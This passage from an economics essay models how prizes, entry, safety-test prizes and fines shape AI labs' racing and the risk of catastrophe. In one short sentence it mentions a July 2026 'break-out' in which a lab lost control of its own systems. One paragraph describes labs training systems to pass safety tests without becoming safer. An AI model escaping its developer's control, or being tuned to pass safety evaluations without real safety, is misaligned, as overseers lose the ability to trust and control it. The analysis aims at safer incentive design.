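| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Each new lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. It also reduces the share of the industry's danger that each lab counts as its own, from a half with two labs to a third with three and a quarter with four. With four labs, each already puts everything it can into stronger models, so a fifth makes no further difference.

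These figures assume that the danger from each lab shrinks as others join. If that danger stays the same, the racing hurdle hardly depends on the number of labs. By Gan's formula, the hurdle is 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 8.0 percent with four.

But each lab now adds to the danger. If a fourth lab joined and all four raced as hard as the first three had, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 84 percent. To keep it at 75 percent, each lab would have to cut its research share from 50 to just under 25 percent. For that, the hurdle would have to fall to about 6.8 percent, but it falls only to 8.0 percent.

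A prize that attracts a fourth lab can still reduce risk if it makes all the labs careful enough. Tripling each lab's guaranteed stake lowers the hurdle for three labs from 8.3 to 4.5 percent. If the stakes attract a fourth lab, which also receives one, the hurdle rises to only 5.5 percent. It would take nine labs to bring it back to 8.3 percent. If each lab adds its own danger, the fourth lab raises the probability of catastrophe from 49 percent to at most 59 percent, still well below 75 percent. This is more encouraging than the raffle example because a catastrophe would destroy the stakes.

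Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the very different conclusion that two competitors are the worst number and more make the race safer. Players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the most reckless player's choice determines the risk. Since a player that is more careful than its rivals gives up power without making anyone safer, all players end up equally reckless.

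A player that goes further than the others raises its chance of winning, but it also bears the full increase in danger. Polborn points out that dying is just as bad for a player when others die too. With more rivals, a little extra power is less likely to win the prize, so players have less reason to take the risk.

In Polborn's example, risk rises in proportion to recklessness, and winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. If a player's odds of winning depend on the cube of its power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 6.7 percent with two players to 6.1 percent with three and 5.2 percent with four. If power is ten times as decisive, it falls from 42 to 39 to 35 percent.

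Gan and Polborn agree more than their conclusions suggest. Suppose a catastrophe destroys a prize $\Pi$ for the winner and a stake $B$ that each lab would otherwise keep. In both models, a lab's private reward for going a little faster is then proportional to

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\times\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}$$

With Gan's ratio of three between prize and stake, this is 0.30 for two labs, 0.33 for three and 0.32 for four, so an extra lab hardly changes the reward for speed. The models differ in how much danger each lab weighs against that reward. In Gan's main version, each lab counts a smaller share of the danger as others join. In the version with a fixed danger per lab, each lab counts the same amount as others join, but the total grows. In Polborn's model, a lab counts all of the danger if it moves ahead and adds none if it only keeps level.

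Polborn's result also requires that the prize be no larger than the stake. That condition may well hold for people who fear for their lives, but a company that fears only for its business may have more to win than to lose. With a prize three times the stake and odds that depend on the cube of power, the probability of catastrophe in Polborn's model rises from 47 percent with two labs to 50 percent with three, then falls to 49 percent with four. Larger guaranteed stakes would therefore make extra competitors less likely to do harm.

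Even under Polborn's assumptions, the effect of a newcomer depends on how much it values winning, because the player that values victory most sets the level of recklessness for everyone. If the third player values winning twice as much as the first two, the probability of catastrophe in the first example rises from 6.7 to 11 percent, instead of falling to 6.1. Extra labs make it more likely that at least one is unusually eager to win. Maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium in this model. Polborn assumes that players will coordinate on the safest one, but that is probably harder for ten labs than for two.

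Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues and consider only two competitors, which they take to be states. They vary how much the loser's precautions affect overall safety, giving the winner's precautions a weight of $\gamma$ and the loser's a weight of $1-\gamma$. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases.

The reason is that part of the benefit of a state's precautions now goes to its rival. If neither state knows how capable it is, the change multiplies the precautions of both by

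$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-e)$$

where $e$ is again the gap between winning and losing as a fraction of the first prize. Suppose each state takes precautions of 0.6 when only the winner's conduct matters, so the risk is 40 percent. If the loser's conduct comes to matter equally and the loser gets nothing, precautions fall to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, precautions fall only to 0.45 and the risk rises to 55 percent. A prize for the loser helps here because a state that may lose still has a reason to make its own work safe.

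These models suggest that the effect of an entrant depends mainly on what causes catastrophes. If the danger lies in reaching some unknown level of capability, only the frontier matters, and Polborn's assumption is reasonable. If the danger is that a lab loses control of its own systems, every lab is a separate source of risk. OpenAI's break-out in July 2026 was an accident of this second kind. I would expect more companies running similar agents to lead to more such accidents, though not necessarily to make each lab more reckless.

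### New entrants and labs that would otherwise quit

A prize can also raise the number of labs by keeping one from leaving. A lab already in the race has paid much of its fixed cost and can't get it back, so it will stay for a smaller expected return than a newcomer would need to enter. Suppose a fourth lab has already spent 5 of its fixed cost of 8. It will stay for a single prize of 100, because it expects 6.3 after the cost of its effort and continuing costs only 3 more. A second prize would then pay it for something it would have done anyway. If continuing costs 7 instead, the lab stays only if there is a second prize.

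When a lab quits, its rivals may take over its chips and staff. The industry then has the same resources divided among fewer labs, the reverse of the fragmentation that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied. A newcomer may bring new resources, as in Gan's model, but while chips are scarce it will also have to outbid other labs for some of them.

A laggard can raise the danger even if its own systems are harmless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that choose when to stop developing a technology, the risk depends only on the leader's technology. But a leader with a close rival may go further than a monopolist would, because each step also takes customers from the rival. If the hazard is 6 percent, a monopolist would stop when its profits grow by 4 percent per step, but a firm that is even with its rival might continue because its own profits grow by 10 percent. A prize that keeps the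 laggard close could therefore make the leader less careful.

The outcome can be better if firms are able to pause. In the cautious equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader goes as far beyond the safe level as it is willing to go, then waits while the follower races to catch up. The follower's speed creates no danger as long as it stays behind. Money that helps the follower catch up does little harm if both firms then slow down, but in the same model they may race instead.

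On the other hand, a laggard who gets nothing for losing has little reason to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck plays almost no part and both sides know their positions in the race, the laggard takes a fraction $1-e$ of the leader's precautions, where $1-e$ is the value of losing relative to winning. With a lead of 0.2 and nothing for the loser, the leader's precautions are 0.2 and the laggard takes none. If losing is worth half as much as winning, the leader's precautions are 0.4 and the laggard's are 0.2. This supports giving something to labs that are already behind, but not attracting new ones.

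It may be better still to get laggards to stop racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest paying competitors that have little chance of winning, or sharing technology with them. They point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb but chose not to enter the race. But such payments give other companies a reason to look as if they are about to join.

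## Whether effort shifts from safety to speed

A prize that makes a lab spend less can still make its systems more dangerous if the cuts fall on safety. Suppose a lab spends 90 on speed and 10 on safety. If a smaller prize spread leads it to spend 75 on speed and 5 on safety, it races less hard but also takes fewer precautions. The raffle and tournament models leave out the choice between speed and safety, but the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues includes it. An intermediate prize could shift the balance in either direction.

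### Paying for measurable results

Buyers can see a model's test scores and release date, but they can't easily see how carefully its developer looked for dangerous behavior before releasing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why that difference matters. When a worker's tasks compete for the same time and attention, paying more for one task leads the worker to move effort to it from the others. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores similarly argue that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect creative thinking.

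Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, they argue, because commercial buildings are more standardized, so buyers can specify the quality they want and check it. A homeowner who paid for speed would get a fast, careless job. In their model, the homeowner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus if the job is worthless without some of the work that nobody can measure.

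If the job keeps some value without that work, a bonus for speed may be worthwhile. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, a payer who can measure speed exactly but cannot measure safety should offer this much for each unit of speed:

$$\text{bonus} = B_{\text{speed}} - m\,B_{\text{safety}}$$

Here the two $B$s are the values to the payer of one more unit of speed and one more unit of safety, and $m$ is the amount of safety work that a unit of speed displaces. Suppose a unit of speed is worth 10 to a ministry and displaces half a unit of safety. If a unit of safety is worth 8, the bonus should be 6 per unit of speed. If safety is worth 20, there should be no bonus. If safety is worth 30, the ministry should charge the lab 5 per unit of speed, even though it wants the system soon.

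Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a payer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. This is a good argument for a smaller prize spread, which can encourage safety work that nobody can measure. It is also an argument against awarding a second prize by test scores, because that would give more labs a reason to concentrate on their scores.

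The argument reverses if speed and safety help each other. For example, work that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. If each unit of speed adds half a unit of safety instead of displacing it, the bonus in the first case should be 14, not 6. The model also assumes that the lab would do some safety work without being paid for it, and that one payer controls all the rewards. In practice, a ministry can stop paying for test scores while customers and investors continue to reward them.

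### How a threshold prize affects different labs

A threshold prize pays for speed too, but how much depends on how close a lab is to qualifying. Suppose every losing lab gets $V_2$, and each lab that qualifies also gets a threshold prize $T$. Being a month faster is then worth

$$p'\,(V_1-V_2) + q'\,T$$

where $p'$ is the increase in the lab's chance of coming first and $q'$ is the increase in its chance of qualifying. If the chance of qualifying, $q$, follows a logistic curve, a common S-shaped curve, then

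$$q' = \frac{q(1-q)}{s}$$

where $s$ measures, in months, how uncertain progress is. For a lab with a 50 percent chance of qualifying, $q(1-q)$ is 0.25. For a lab with a 98 percent chance, it is 0.0196. The threshold prize therefore gives the borderline lab about 13 times as much reason to hurry, whatever the size of the prize. A lab with a 2 percent chance has as little reason to hurry as the one with 98 percent.

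For example, take a first prize of 300, a threshold prize of 40 and an $s$ of two months, with nothing else for the losers. As in Gan's baseline, let a month's head start raise each lab's chance of coming first by 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5. The last column assumes that the payer takes 120 out of the first prize to fund threshold prizes for three labs:

| Chance of qualifying | Value of a month, first prize only | Threshold prize added | Threshold prize split from first prize |
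|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 2% | 5 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The split prize reduces the leading lab's incentive to trade safety for speed but increases the borderline lab's. The added prize reduces neither lab's incentive unless a catastrophe would destroy the prize, in which case it also works as a guaranteed stake that a lab has reason to protect.

With the same numbers, if the leading lab spends an extra month on safety tests, its chance of qualifying falls from 98 to about 97 percent and its expected threshold prize falls by 0.5. The borderline lab's chance falls from 50 to 38 percent, and its expected prize falls by 4.9. A payer can reduce the pressure to skip safety tests by setting a low threshold or a late closing date, so that most of the labs it cares about are almost certain to qualify, while a threshold right at the frontier increases that pressure.

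The factor of 13 depends on the logistic curve. With a normal distribution, it would be about 8. The factor also applies only to a single moment, and a lab with a 2 percent chance today will have more reason to hurry if it gets closer.

### Corner-cutting as a gamble

A lab that cuts corners by skipping tests may gain several months, or it may build on a faulty model and have to start again. Suppose three labs are on course to score 10, 8 and 6, and the middle lab can take a shortcut that raises its score to 12 if it works and lowers it to 4 if it fails.

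If only first place pays, the middle lab has nothing to lose, so it takes the shortcut however unlikely it is to work. If second place pays $V_2$, the lab can secure that money by being careful, so the shortcut is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds $V_2/V_1$, where $V_1$ is the first prize. This threshold is 30 percent when a second prize of 30 is added to a first prize of 100, and 43 percent when 100 is split 70/30.

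The second prize has the opposite effect on the lab in third place. A shortcut that could raise its score from 6 to 9 was useless when only first place paid, but now it might win second place. If third place also pays 30, the middle lab can again gamble without losing anything. Paying every loser was the best way to slow three labs down in the raffle contest, but it does nothing to discourage this gamble.

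*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for contests in which everyone can gamble. All contestants have the same average performance, but each can choose any spread of results around that average, as long as none is below zero. Results vary more widely when the prizes are more unequal, with each prize measured by how much it exceeds the last-place prize. They also vary more when extra contestants compete for the same prizes.

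Their formula gives these standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary, as a percentage of average performance:

| Prizes | Three labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for first place only | 89% | 113% |
| Second prize of 30 added | 67% | 91% |
| Split 70/30 | 61% | 85% |
| Split 50/50 | 45% | 70% |
| 100 for first place, 30 for every other lab | 89% | 113% |

A second prize makes three labs gamble less. But if it attracts a fourth lab, as in the earlier example with a fixed cost of 8, the variation rises to 91 percent, slightly more than with three labs and no second prize. With only two labs, a second prize doesn't affect gambling, because the loser always gets it.

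Fang and colleagues also tested the model on 336 students at Wuhan University, who built their own gambles by placing 100 markers on a scale of possible scores. In groups of four, the standard deviation of these gambles averaged 9.2 when first place paid 370 and every other place 10, and 3.8 when every place but the last paid 130. In pairs competing for 370 or 10, the average was 6.2, so adding two contestants raised it by about half. Smaller changes in the prizes had less certain effects. For example, the difference between evenly stepped prizes and moderately top-heavy ones was small enough to be due to chance.

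The gradual effect of prizes in this model depends on contestants being able to choose lopsided gambles, such as a small chance of a very high score. An older model by Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, which Fang and colleagues discuss, allows only symmetric gambles. In that model, contestants take as much risk as they can if fewer than half of them will win a prize, and none if more than half will. With two equal prizes, three competing labs would take no risk, but five would take as much as possible.

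Both models assume that contestants start out equal, and neither accounts for who is harmed when a gamble fails. If a lab bets on an unusual design and gets a useless model, only the lab loses, but a lab that wrongly bets that an untested agent will behave well may also harm other people.

### Choosing effort and risk together

In Fang and colleagues' main model, contestants can't work harder. Kim and colleagues let contestants choose both effort and risk, and found that a single prize then produces the most effort. One of their examples is the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a contest for the best locomotive. One entrant relied on a horse, which was fairly predictable, while another tried a new design that could have been extremely powerful or failed badly.

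When costs are convex, though, the single prize only ties with other ways of dividing the same money. Working extremely hard is so expensive that the cheapest way to get a chance of an extreme result is to work at a steady pace and gamble on the method. Each contestant's effort $x$ then satisfies

$$x \times \text{marginal cost} = \frac{\text{total prize money}}{n}$$

if last place pays nothing. With three labs, a total of 100 and an effort cost of $x^2/2$, each lab's effort is 5.8, whether the prize is undivided or split 70/30 or 50/50. So splitting the prize reduces gambling without slowing anyone down.

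Adding a second prize of 30 raises effort to 6.6 because there is more money to win. According to an extension of Fang and colleagues' model, if last place also wins a prize, labs respond only to the amounts by which the other prizes exceed it. Giving 30 to both losers therefore lowers effort to 4.8, but the labs gamble as much as they would for a single prize. To reduce both effort and gambling, a payer has to narrow the gap between first and second prize and also pay last place. For example, prizes of 50, 50 and 20 lower effort to 4.5 and cut the variation in results from 89 to 45 percent of the average.

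These results assume that changing the level of risk takes no resources. Kim and colleagues note that if reducing risk does take resources, a single prize produces strictly more effort than any other division, even with convex costs. That seems the more realistic case for AI, since safety tests take time and computing power. If taking risks required resources instead, a single prize would produce the least effort. They also point out that an organizer who dislikes variable results may prefer to share the prize even if that reduces effort. This would apply to an organizer worried about AI accidents.

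### Shortcuts that break a rule

Taking a shortcut that a rule forbids is cheating, which economists have studied in work such as *Cheating in contests* (Gilpatric, 2011). The chance of getting caught changes the effect of a second prize.

Suppose two equal labs compete for a single prize of 100. A lab that secretly skips a required test wins 70 percent of the time instead of 50, but gets nothing if an inspector catches it. An honest lab wins 50 on average, and a cheating lab wins 70 times its chance of escaping detection, so honesty is the better choice if the inspector catches more than about 29 percent of cheats. Adding a second prize of 30 raises the average to 65 for an honest lab and 79 for an undetected cheat. The required detection rate falls to about 18 percent, because a caught lab now loses the second prize too. If a caught lab instead drops to second place and keeps the 30, the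 required rate is again about 29 percent. In this example, a second prize lowers the required detection rate only if caught labs forfeit it.

These figures assume an honest rival. But as *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* points out, the return to cheating depends on whether others cheat, so the same rules can lead to more than one outcome. In the contest for a single prize, suppose an honest lab wins 30 percent of the time against a cheat, and inspectors catch 35 percent of cheats. If each lab expects the other to be honest, honesty is worth 50 and cheating 45.5, so both stay honest. If each expects the other to cheat, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 32.5, so both cheat.

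According to the paper, giving the first prize to the best contestant who did not cheat makes this problem less likely. In the example, an honest lab would then win whenever the inspector caught its rival. Against a rival that cheated, honesty would be worth 54.5 and cheating about 44, so honesty would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

The incentive to cheat also depends on who is ahead. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* (2010) finds that the leader has more incentive to cheat when audits are rare, and the trailing contestant has more when they are common. A likely reason is that cheating changes the odds more when the contestants are closely matched. Suppose the leading lab wins 70 percent of the time if both labs are honest or both cheat, 84 percent if only it cheats, and 51 percent if only the trailing lab does. When audits are common and each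 lab expects the other to be honest, cheating raises the leader's chance of winning by 14 points and the trailing lab's by 19. When audits are rare and each expects the other to cheat, cheating raises the leader's chance by 19 points and the trailing lab's by 14.

The paper also finds that audits deter cheating more efficiently if their frequency depends on a contestant's starting position or final rank. An inspector with few staff might therefore watch the leading lab most closely. However, the result applies to contestants who break a known rule, and much of the corner-cutting in AI development doesn't violate any rule.

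Stricter rules or smaller prizes don't always reduce corner-cutting. *Cheating in contests* (2016), a model of doping in sport, finds that in a raffle-type contest, more testing or a lower prize can, but need not, increase drug use if drugs are a substitute for training. The AI equivalent would be a lab that responds to a smaller prize by buying fewer chips and skipping more tests. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests* finds that banning all misconduct may not minimize it in a contest between two equal competitors.

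### Releasing a product before testing it

A lab can also cut corners by releasing a product early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release an AI product at once or spend the first of two periods testing it. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, it keeps a share $k > 1/2$ of the market when the other firm enters. The follower gets the remaining $1-k$, which is like a second prize taken out of the first.

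Suppose a market served by safe products is worth 100 in each period, and each product has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe. Releasing an unsafe product to the whole market costs 200 in liability. On average, early release earns 60 (60 percent of 100) and costs 80 (40 percent of 200) in the first period, a loss of 20. Suppose also that testing finds every fault, and that there is a 48 percent chance both products are safe, in which case the firms compete in the second period.

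Going first gives a firm $k$ of that later market instead of half. These are the results for three sizes of the follower's share:

| Follower's share | Expected gain from going first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.6 | Both release early |
| 20% | 14.4 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 35% | 7.2 | Both wait |

In the middle row, a firm that releases alone loses 20 to gain 14.4, so it prefers to wait. But if its rival is also releasing early, they share the market and the losses, so each loses only 10. Releasing is then worthwhile, even though both firms would earn more if they both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

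In this example, the follower needs at least 29 percent of the market to rule out early release. If the products were always both safe or both unsafe, it would need 33 percent, because the firms would be more likely to compete in the later market. This suggests that a second prize needs to be larger when labs build their systems in similar ways.

A large market share for the follower can also delay releases that would have increased the firms' combined profits. When tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Suppose that any fault would affect both products, the chance of a fault is 59 percent, liability is 100, and tests find 80 percent of faults. If the follower would get 40 percent of the market, both firms wait and earn a combined total of about 20, compared with about 23 when the follower would get 10 percent and both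 release early.

That delay harms the firms but may not harm anyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is large, it is best if both firms wait, unless later benefits matter considerably more than present ones. Their model assumes that any fault shows up in the first period and that withdrawing the product ends the harm. If neither were true, an early release would teach the firms less and could do much more damage.

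## Prizes paid only for systems that pass safety tests

A lab with an unsafe system can win the prizes discussed so far. If the payer also requires the system to pass a safety test, a lab that skips safety work saves time but may lose the prize.

### How large the prize has to be

Suppose two equal labs compete for a first prize of 100 and a second prize of 30, so the prize spread is 70. Safety work delays a lab enough to lower its chance of winning by 8 percentage points, whatever its rival does. This lowers the lab's expected prize by 8 percent of 70, or 5.6.

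Now a ministry offers a further prize $P$ to every lab whose system passes a safety test. If safe systems pass with probability $q_s$ and unsafe ones with probability $q_u$, safety work raises the lab's expected prize by $P(q_s - q_u)$. The lab does the work if

$$P\,(q_s - q_u) > \text{cost of delay}$$

If safe systems always pass and unsafe ones pass half the time, $P$ must exceed 5.6/0.5 = 11.2. A prize without a test doesn't affect this decision, however large it is, because the lab gets it either way.

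The required prize rises quickly as the test becomes easier to pass without being safe:

| Unsafe systems that pass | Prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 11.2 |
| 80% | 28 |
| 90% | 56 |
| 95% | 112 |

In the last row, the safety prize is larger than the first prize in the race. Allowing retakes also makes a larger safety prize necessary. An unsafe system with an independent 50 percent chance of passing each attempt will pass within three attempts 87.5 percent of the time, so the required prize rises to 44.8. The prize must also be larger if the test fails some safe systems. If 80 percent of safe systems and 50 percent of unsafe ones pass, the prize must exceed 18.7.

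A prize can also give labs a reason to make the test less informative. Suppose a lab can spend 1 to train its system for the test, which raises an unsafe system's chance of passing from 50 to 90 percent without making it any safer. With a prize of 20, the lab expects to gain 10 if it does nothing, 14.4 if it does the safety work and 17 if it trains for the test. Training for the test is the lab's best choice for any prize between 2.5 and 46. If a ministry offered 12, thinking that 11.2 was enough to get the lab to do the safety work, the lab would instead train for the test and improve its scores without making its system safer.

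If two labs are so close that the safety work lowers a lab's chance of winning by 30 percentage points instead of 8, the required prize rises from 11.2 to 42. The prize also grows with the spread between first and second place. It is 16 percent of the spread in the original example, so if the spread were 100 billion dollars, the ministry would have to offer each lab more than 16 billion.

These figures assume the winner can also collect the prize. If only the loser can, a lab will get it only about half the time, so the prize must exceed 17 to 19, depending on what the rival does.

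### Government contracts and purchase commitments

A government can attach a safety condition to money it would have spent anyway. Suppose it already pays each lab 20 for AI services. That payment does nothing for safety if the lab gets it regardless, but if the government buys only systems that pass the test, the same 20 works as a prize, well above 11.2. The economists who recommended second prizes through public procurement also proposed such contracts.

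The safety condition is weaker if the government is less willing to refuse a system that fails. If officials waive the rule for half of the unsafe systems that fail, 75 percent of unsafe systems get the contract instead of 50, and the required payment doubles to 22.4. Refusing is easier when another supplier has a system that is nearly as good, so intermediate prizes that keep a second supplier in business may make the safety condition on the first more credible. The race models leave out this possible benefit of intermediate prizes.

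Someone also has to build the tests before a contract can depend on them. In a critique of a proposed US federal framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identifies "unstated prerequisites". The framework's evaluations of severe risks, outside audits and "procurement gate" all depend on other steps being taken first.

An advance market commitment is a promise, made before a product is available, to buy it if it meets a stated standard. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidize vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. A manufacturer could claim part of the subsidy only if its vaccine met a published specification, and it had to supply further doses at a capped price. GSK and Pfizer signed supply agreements in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India followed in 2020.

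The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines is a useful precedent for paying several companies to meet one standard. It is weaker evidence that such a commitment can prompt new research, because GSK and Pfizer had largely developed their vaccines before it took effect. The standard was also easier to write than one for AI would be, because a clinical trial can measure the antibody response to a vaccine, while nobody has a comparable measure of how an AI system will behave in situations its testers did not anticipate.

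### Rewards and penalties

A fine for failing the test can replace the prize for passing it. With a fine of 11.2 and no prize, safety work still saves a lab 5.6 on average. If three labs are all safe, prizes of 11.2 each cost the payer 33.6, while the fine costs it nothing. A fine also gives labs no money to spend on racing and attracts no newcomers. But it requires legal power over the labs, whereas any buyer can offer a prize.

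*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and penalties in the game of safe and unsafe labs described earlier. In this version, the labs reward and penalize each other by changing a rival's speed instead of its income. A safe lab can slow a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also speed up a rival that was safe, by sharing knowledge or staff. Either choice also slows the lab itself.

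The aim is to make labs safe in short races where the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, the range in which they were unsafe to their own cost. Rewards help only if they add more speed than they cost the giver. If a reward adds $a$ to the rival's speed and costs the giver $g$, labs that reward safety tend to displace unsafe ones when the risk exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1 + a - g}{3s}$$

where $s$ is the speed of an unsafe lab. With $s = 1.5$, a reward that adds 3 and costs 1.5 lowers the threshold from 78 to 44 percent. If it costs as much as it adds, the threshold stays at 78.

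Penalties can work even when they slow the punisher as much as its rival. If a safe lab can stop an unsafe rival completely by stopping itself too, safe play prevails over the whole range from 33 to 78 percent. Rewards help safe play spread while labs give them, but few labs keep doing so, because a safe lab that accepts rewards and gives none always does better than one that gives them.

In this model, penalties backfire when the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, because labs then earn more by being unsafe and very effective penalties hold them back. Rewards do not have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft. As before, the analysis leaves out harm to anyone outside the labs.

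Rewards look harmless here partly because a safe lab creates no danger by going faster. If speed is itself dangerous, as in Gan's model, a reward that labs can spend on chips could make a catastrophe more likely. The risk is greatest when unsafe systems often pass the test, because the money then goes to unsafe labs too.

### Paying for a slower pace

A payer could also reward caution every year, without waiting for a finished system. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the US research organization RAND, gives a formula for how large the reward would have to be. Two countries choose in each round between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. If AGI does not arrive in that round, which happens with probability $p$, the countries earn an interim return and go on to the next. The first country to reach AGI gets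 $A$ and the other gets $B$. If either one accelerated, both also lose $c$.

If one country accelerates and the other does not, the slower one comes first with probability $x$, which is below one half. When the countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, neither gains by accelerating alone if

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\big] < C - F$$

Here $C$ is a country's interim return when both keep to the normal pace, and $F$ is its interim return when it alone accelerates.

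With a spread of 70 and an $x$ of 42 percent, accelerating is worth 5.6, as in the example of the two labs. Suppose the shared cost is 2. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country has to earn only 0.4 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be 3.6. The bonus for caution can be smaller per round when AGI is further off because a country can expect to collect it more times before AGI arrives, nine times if the chance is 10 percent.

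A bonus of 0.4 would keep two careful countries from starting to race, but it would not stop two that were already racing. A country whose rival accelerates suffers the shared loss either way, so it can't avoid that loss by slowing down. It would need a bonus of about 0.62 per round to slow down while its rival kept racing, if interim returns are otherwise equal.

Abraham and colleagues do not propose a prize or any other way to raise the payoff for developing AI at the normal pace. No authority over both the United States and China exists to pay such a prize, though each government could pay its own labs. The government would then have to check how fast its labs were developing AI, which may be harder than testing a finished system.

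### More safety work, but a faster race

A safety condition can succeed in getting labs to do more safety work and still leave them racing. Gan calculates what happens when an outside rule makes all three labs spend more of their computing power on safety research:

| Computing power for safety | Computing power for stronger models | Probability of catastrophe, racing | Probability of catastrophe, common rule on speed |
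|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Racing labs respond to the rule by going faster. Because they know more about safety, a month's delay removes less danger, while a month's head start is worth as much as before. Interpolating between Gan's other results suggests that the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if labs had kept their research share at 50 percent. The faster race therefore cancels a little over a quarter of the benefit. The labs in the last row have no computing power left for customers. Real labs need that revenue, so they might speed up less.

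The fall from 75 to 54 percent is modest partly because safety research has diminishing returns in this model. Five times as much computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast.

A prize could work somewhat better than a rule if a catastrophe would destroy the prize, because the prize would then add to each lab's guaranteed stake. A prize of 16 percent of the spread, as in the first example, would be 48 for each lab in Gan's baseline. That would raise each lab's stake from 100 to 148 and lower the racing hurdle from 8.3 to 6.8 percent a month. This would counteract the speed-up but might not cancel it.

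The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to a rule on safety work than to a prize. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

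The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and neither Gan nor Mascellino mentions payment for a good audit. A lab that skipped the safety work in the first example would therefore still gain 5.6 and risk only its reputation.

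A government offering a prize could still use the audits, because it would need somebody to test the systems. Gan notes that companies do not have to publish the results, so the government would have to demand them as a condition of payment. The government should probably also choose the auditor, since a lab that picks and pays its own may look for a lenient one. Gan also points out that writing the accord into law would make the audits binding but still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

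### Whether the test becomes another finishing line

Labs may race to pass the test, and how much they do so depends on the terms of the prize. Suppose the prize is 11.2 and a lab has a 50 percent chance of meeting its closing date. With the same uncertainty about progress as in the earlier example of a threshold prize, being a month faster is worth 1.4 to that lab. Without a closing date, a lab that takes a month longer loses only a month's interest, which is about 0.03 at Gan's discount rate. Removing the date therefore removes nearly all of the pressure to race.

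The number of recipients also affects how hard labs race. If the ministry pays only the first two labs to pass, it has created a rank prize, and three labs will compete to avoid coming last. A fixed fund, like the one for pneumococcal vaccines, causes a milder version of this problem if companies draw on it in the order they qualify. The ministry could wait and divide the fund equally among the labs that pass, but each share might then be too small to make safety work worthwhile. A fund of 36 gives three labs 12 each, which is enough, but four labs would get only 9 each.

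Paying every lab that passes avoids this but may attract more labs. In the earlier example, where entry has a fixed cost of 8, a prize of 11.2 would cover that cost by itself, so companies with safe systems would enter even with no hope of winning the race. The ministry could discourage such entry by replacing part of the prize with a fine for failing.

A prize with no closing date also lets a lab release an unsafe system, win the race, and then do the safety work and collect the prize. To prevent this, the ministry can refuse to pay for any system released before passing the test. To qualify, each lab then has to finish the safety work before its own release, but it doesn't have to rush to meet a shared deadline.

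## Experiments on prizes, entry and unsafe choices

The formulas above assume that people respond to prizes as a calculating contestant would. Economists can test this in a laboratory, where they set the prizes and record every choice. In the experiment most like an AI race, people choose between safe and unsafe development, but the prizes stay fixed. Experiments that vary the prizes mostly measure effort.

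### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a technology company. They used the game of safe and unsafe labs described earlier, in which an unsafe company moves 1.5 steps per round instead of one and earns 1.4 points more, whatever its rival does. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each.

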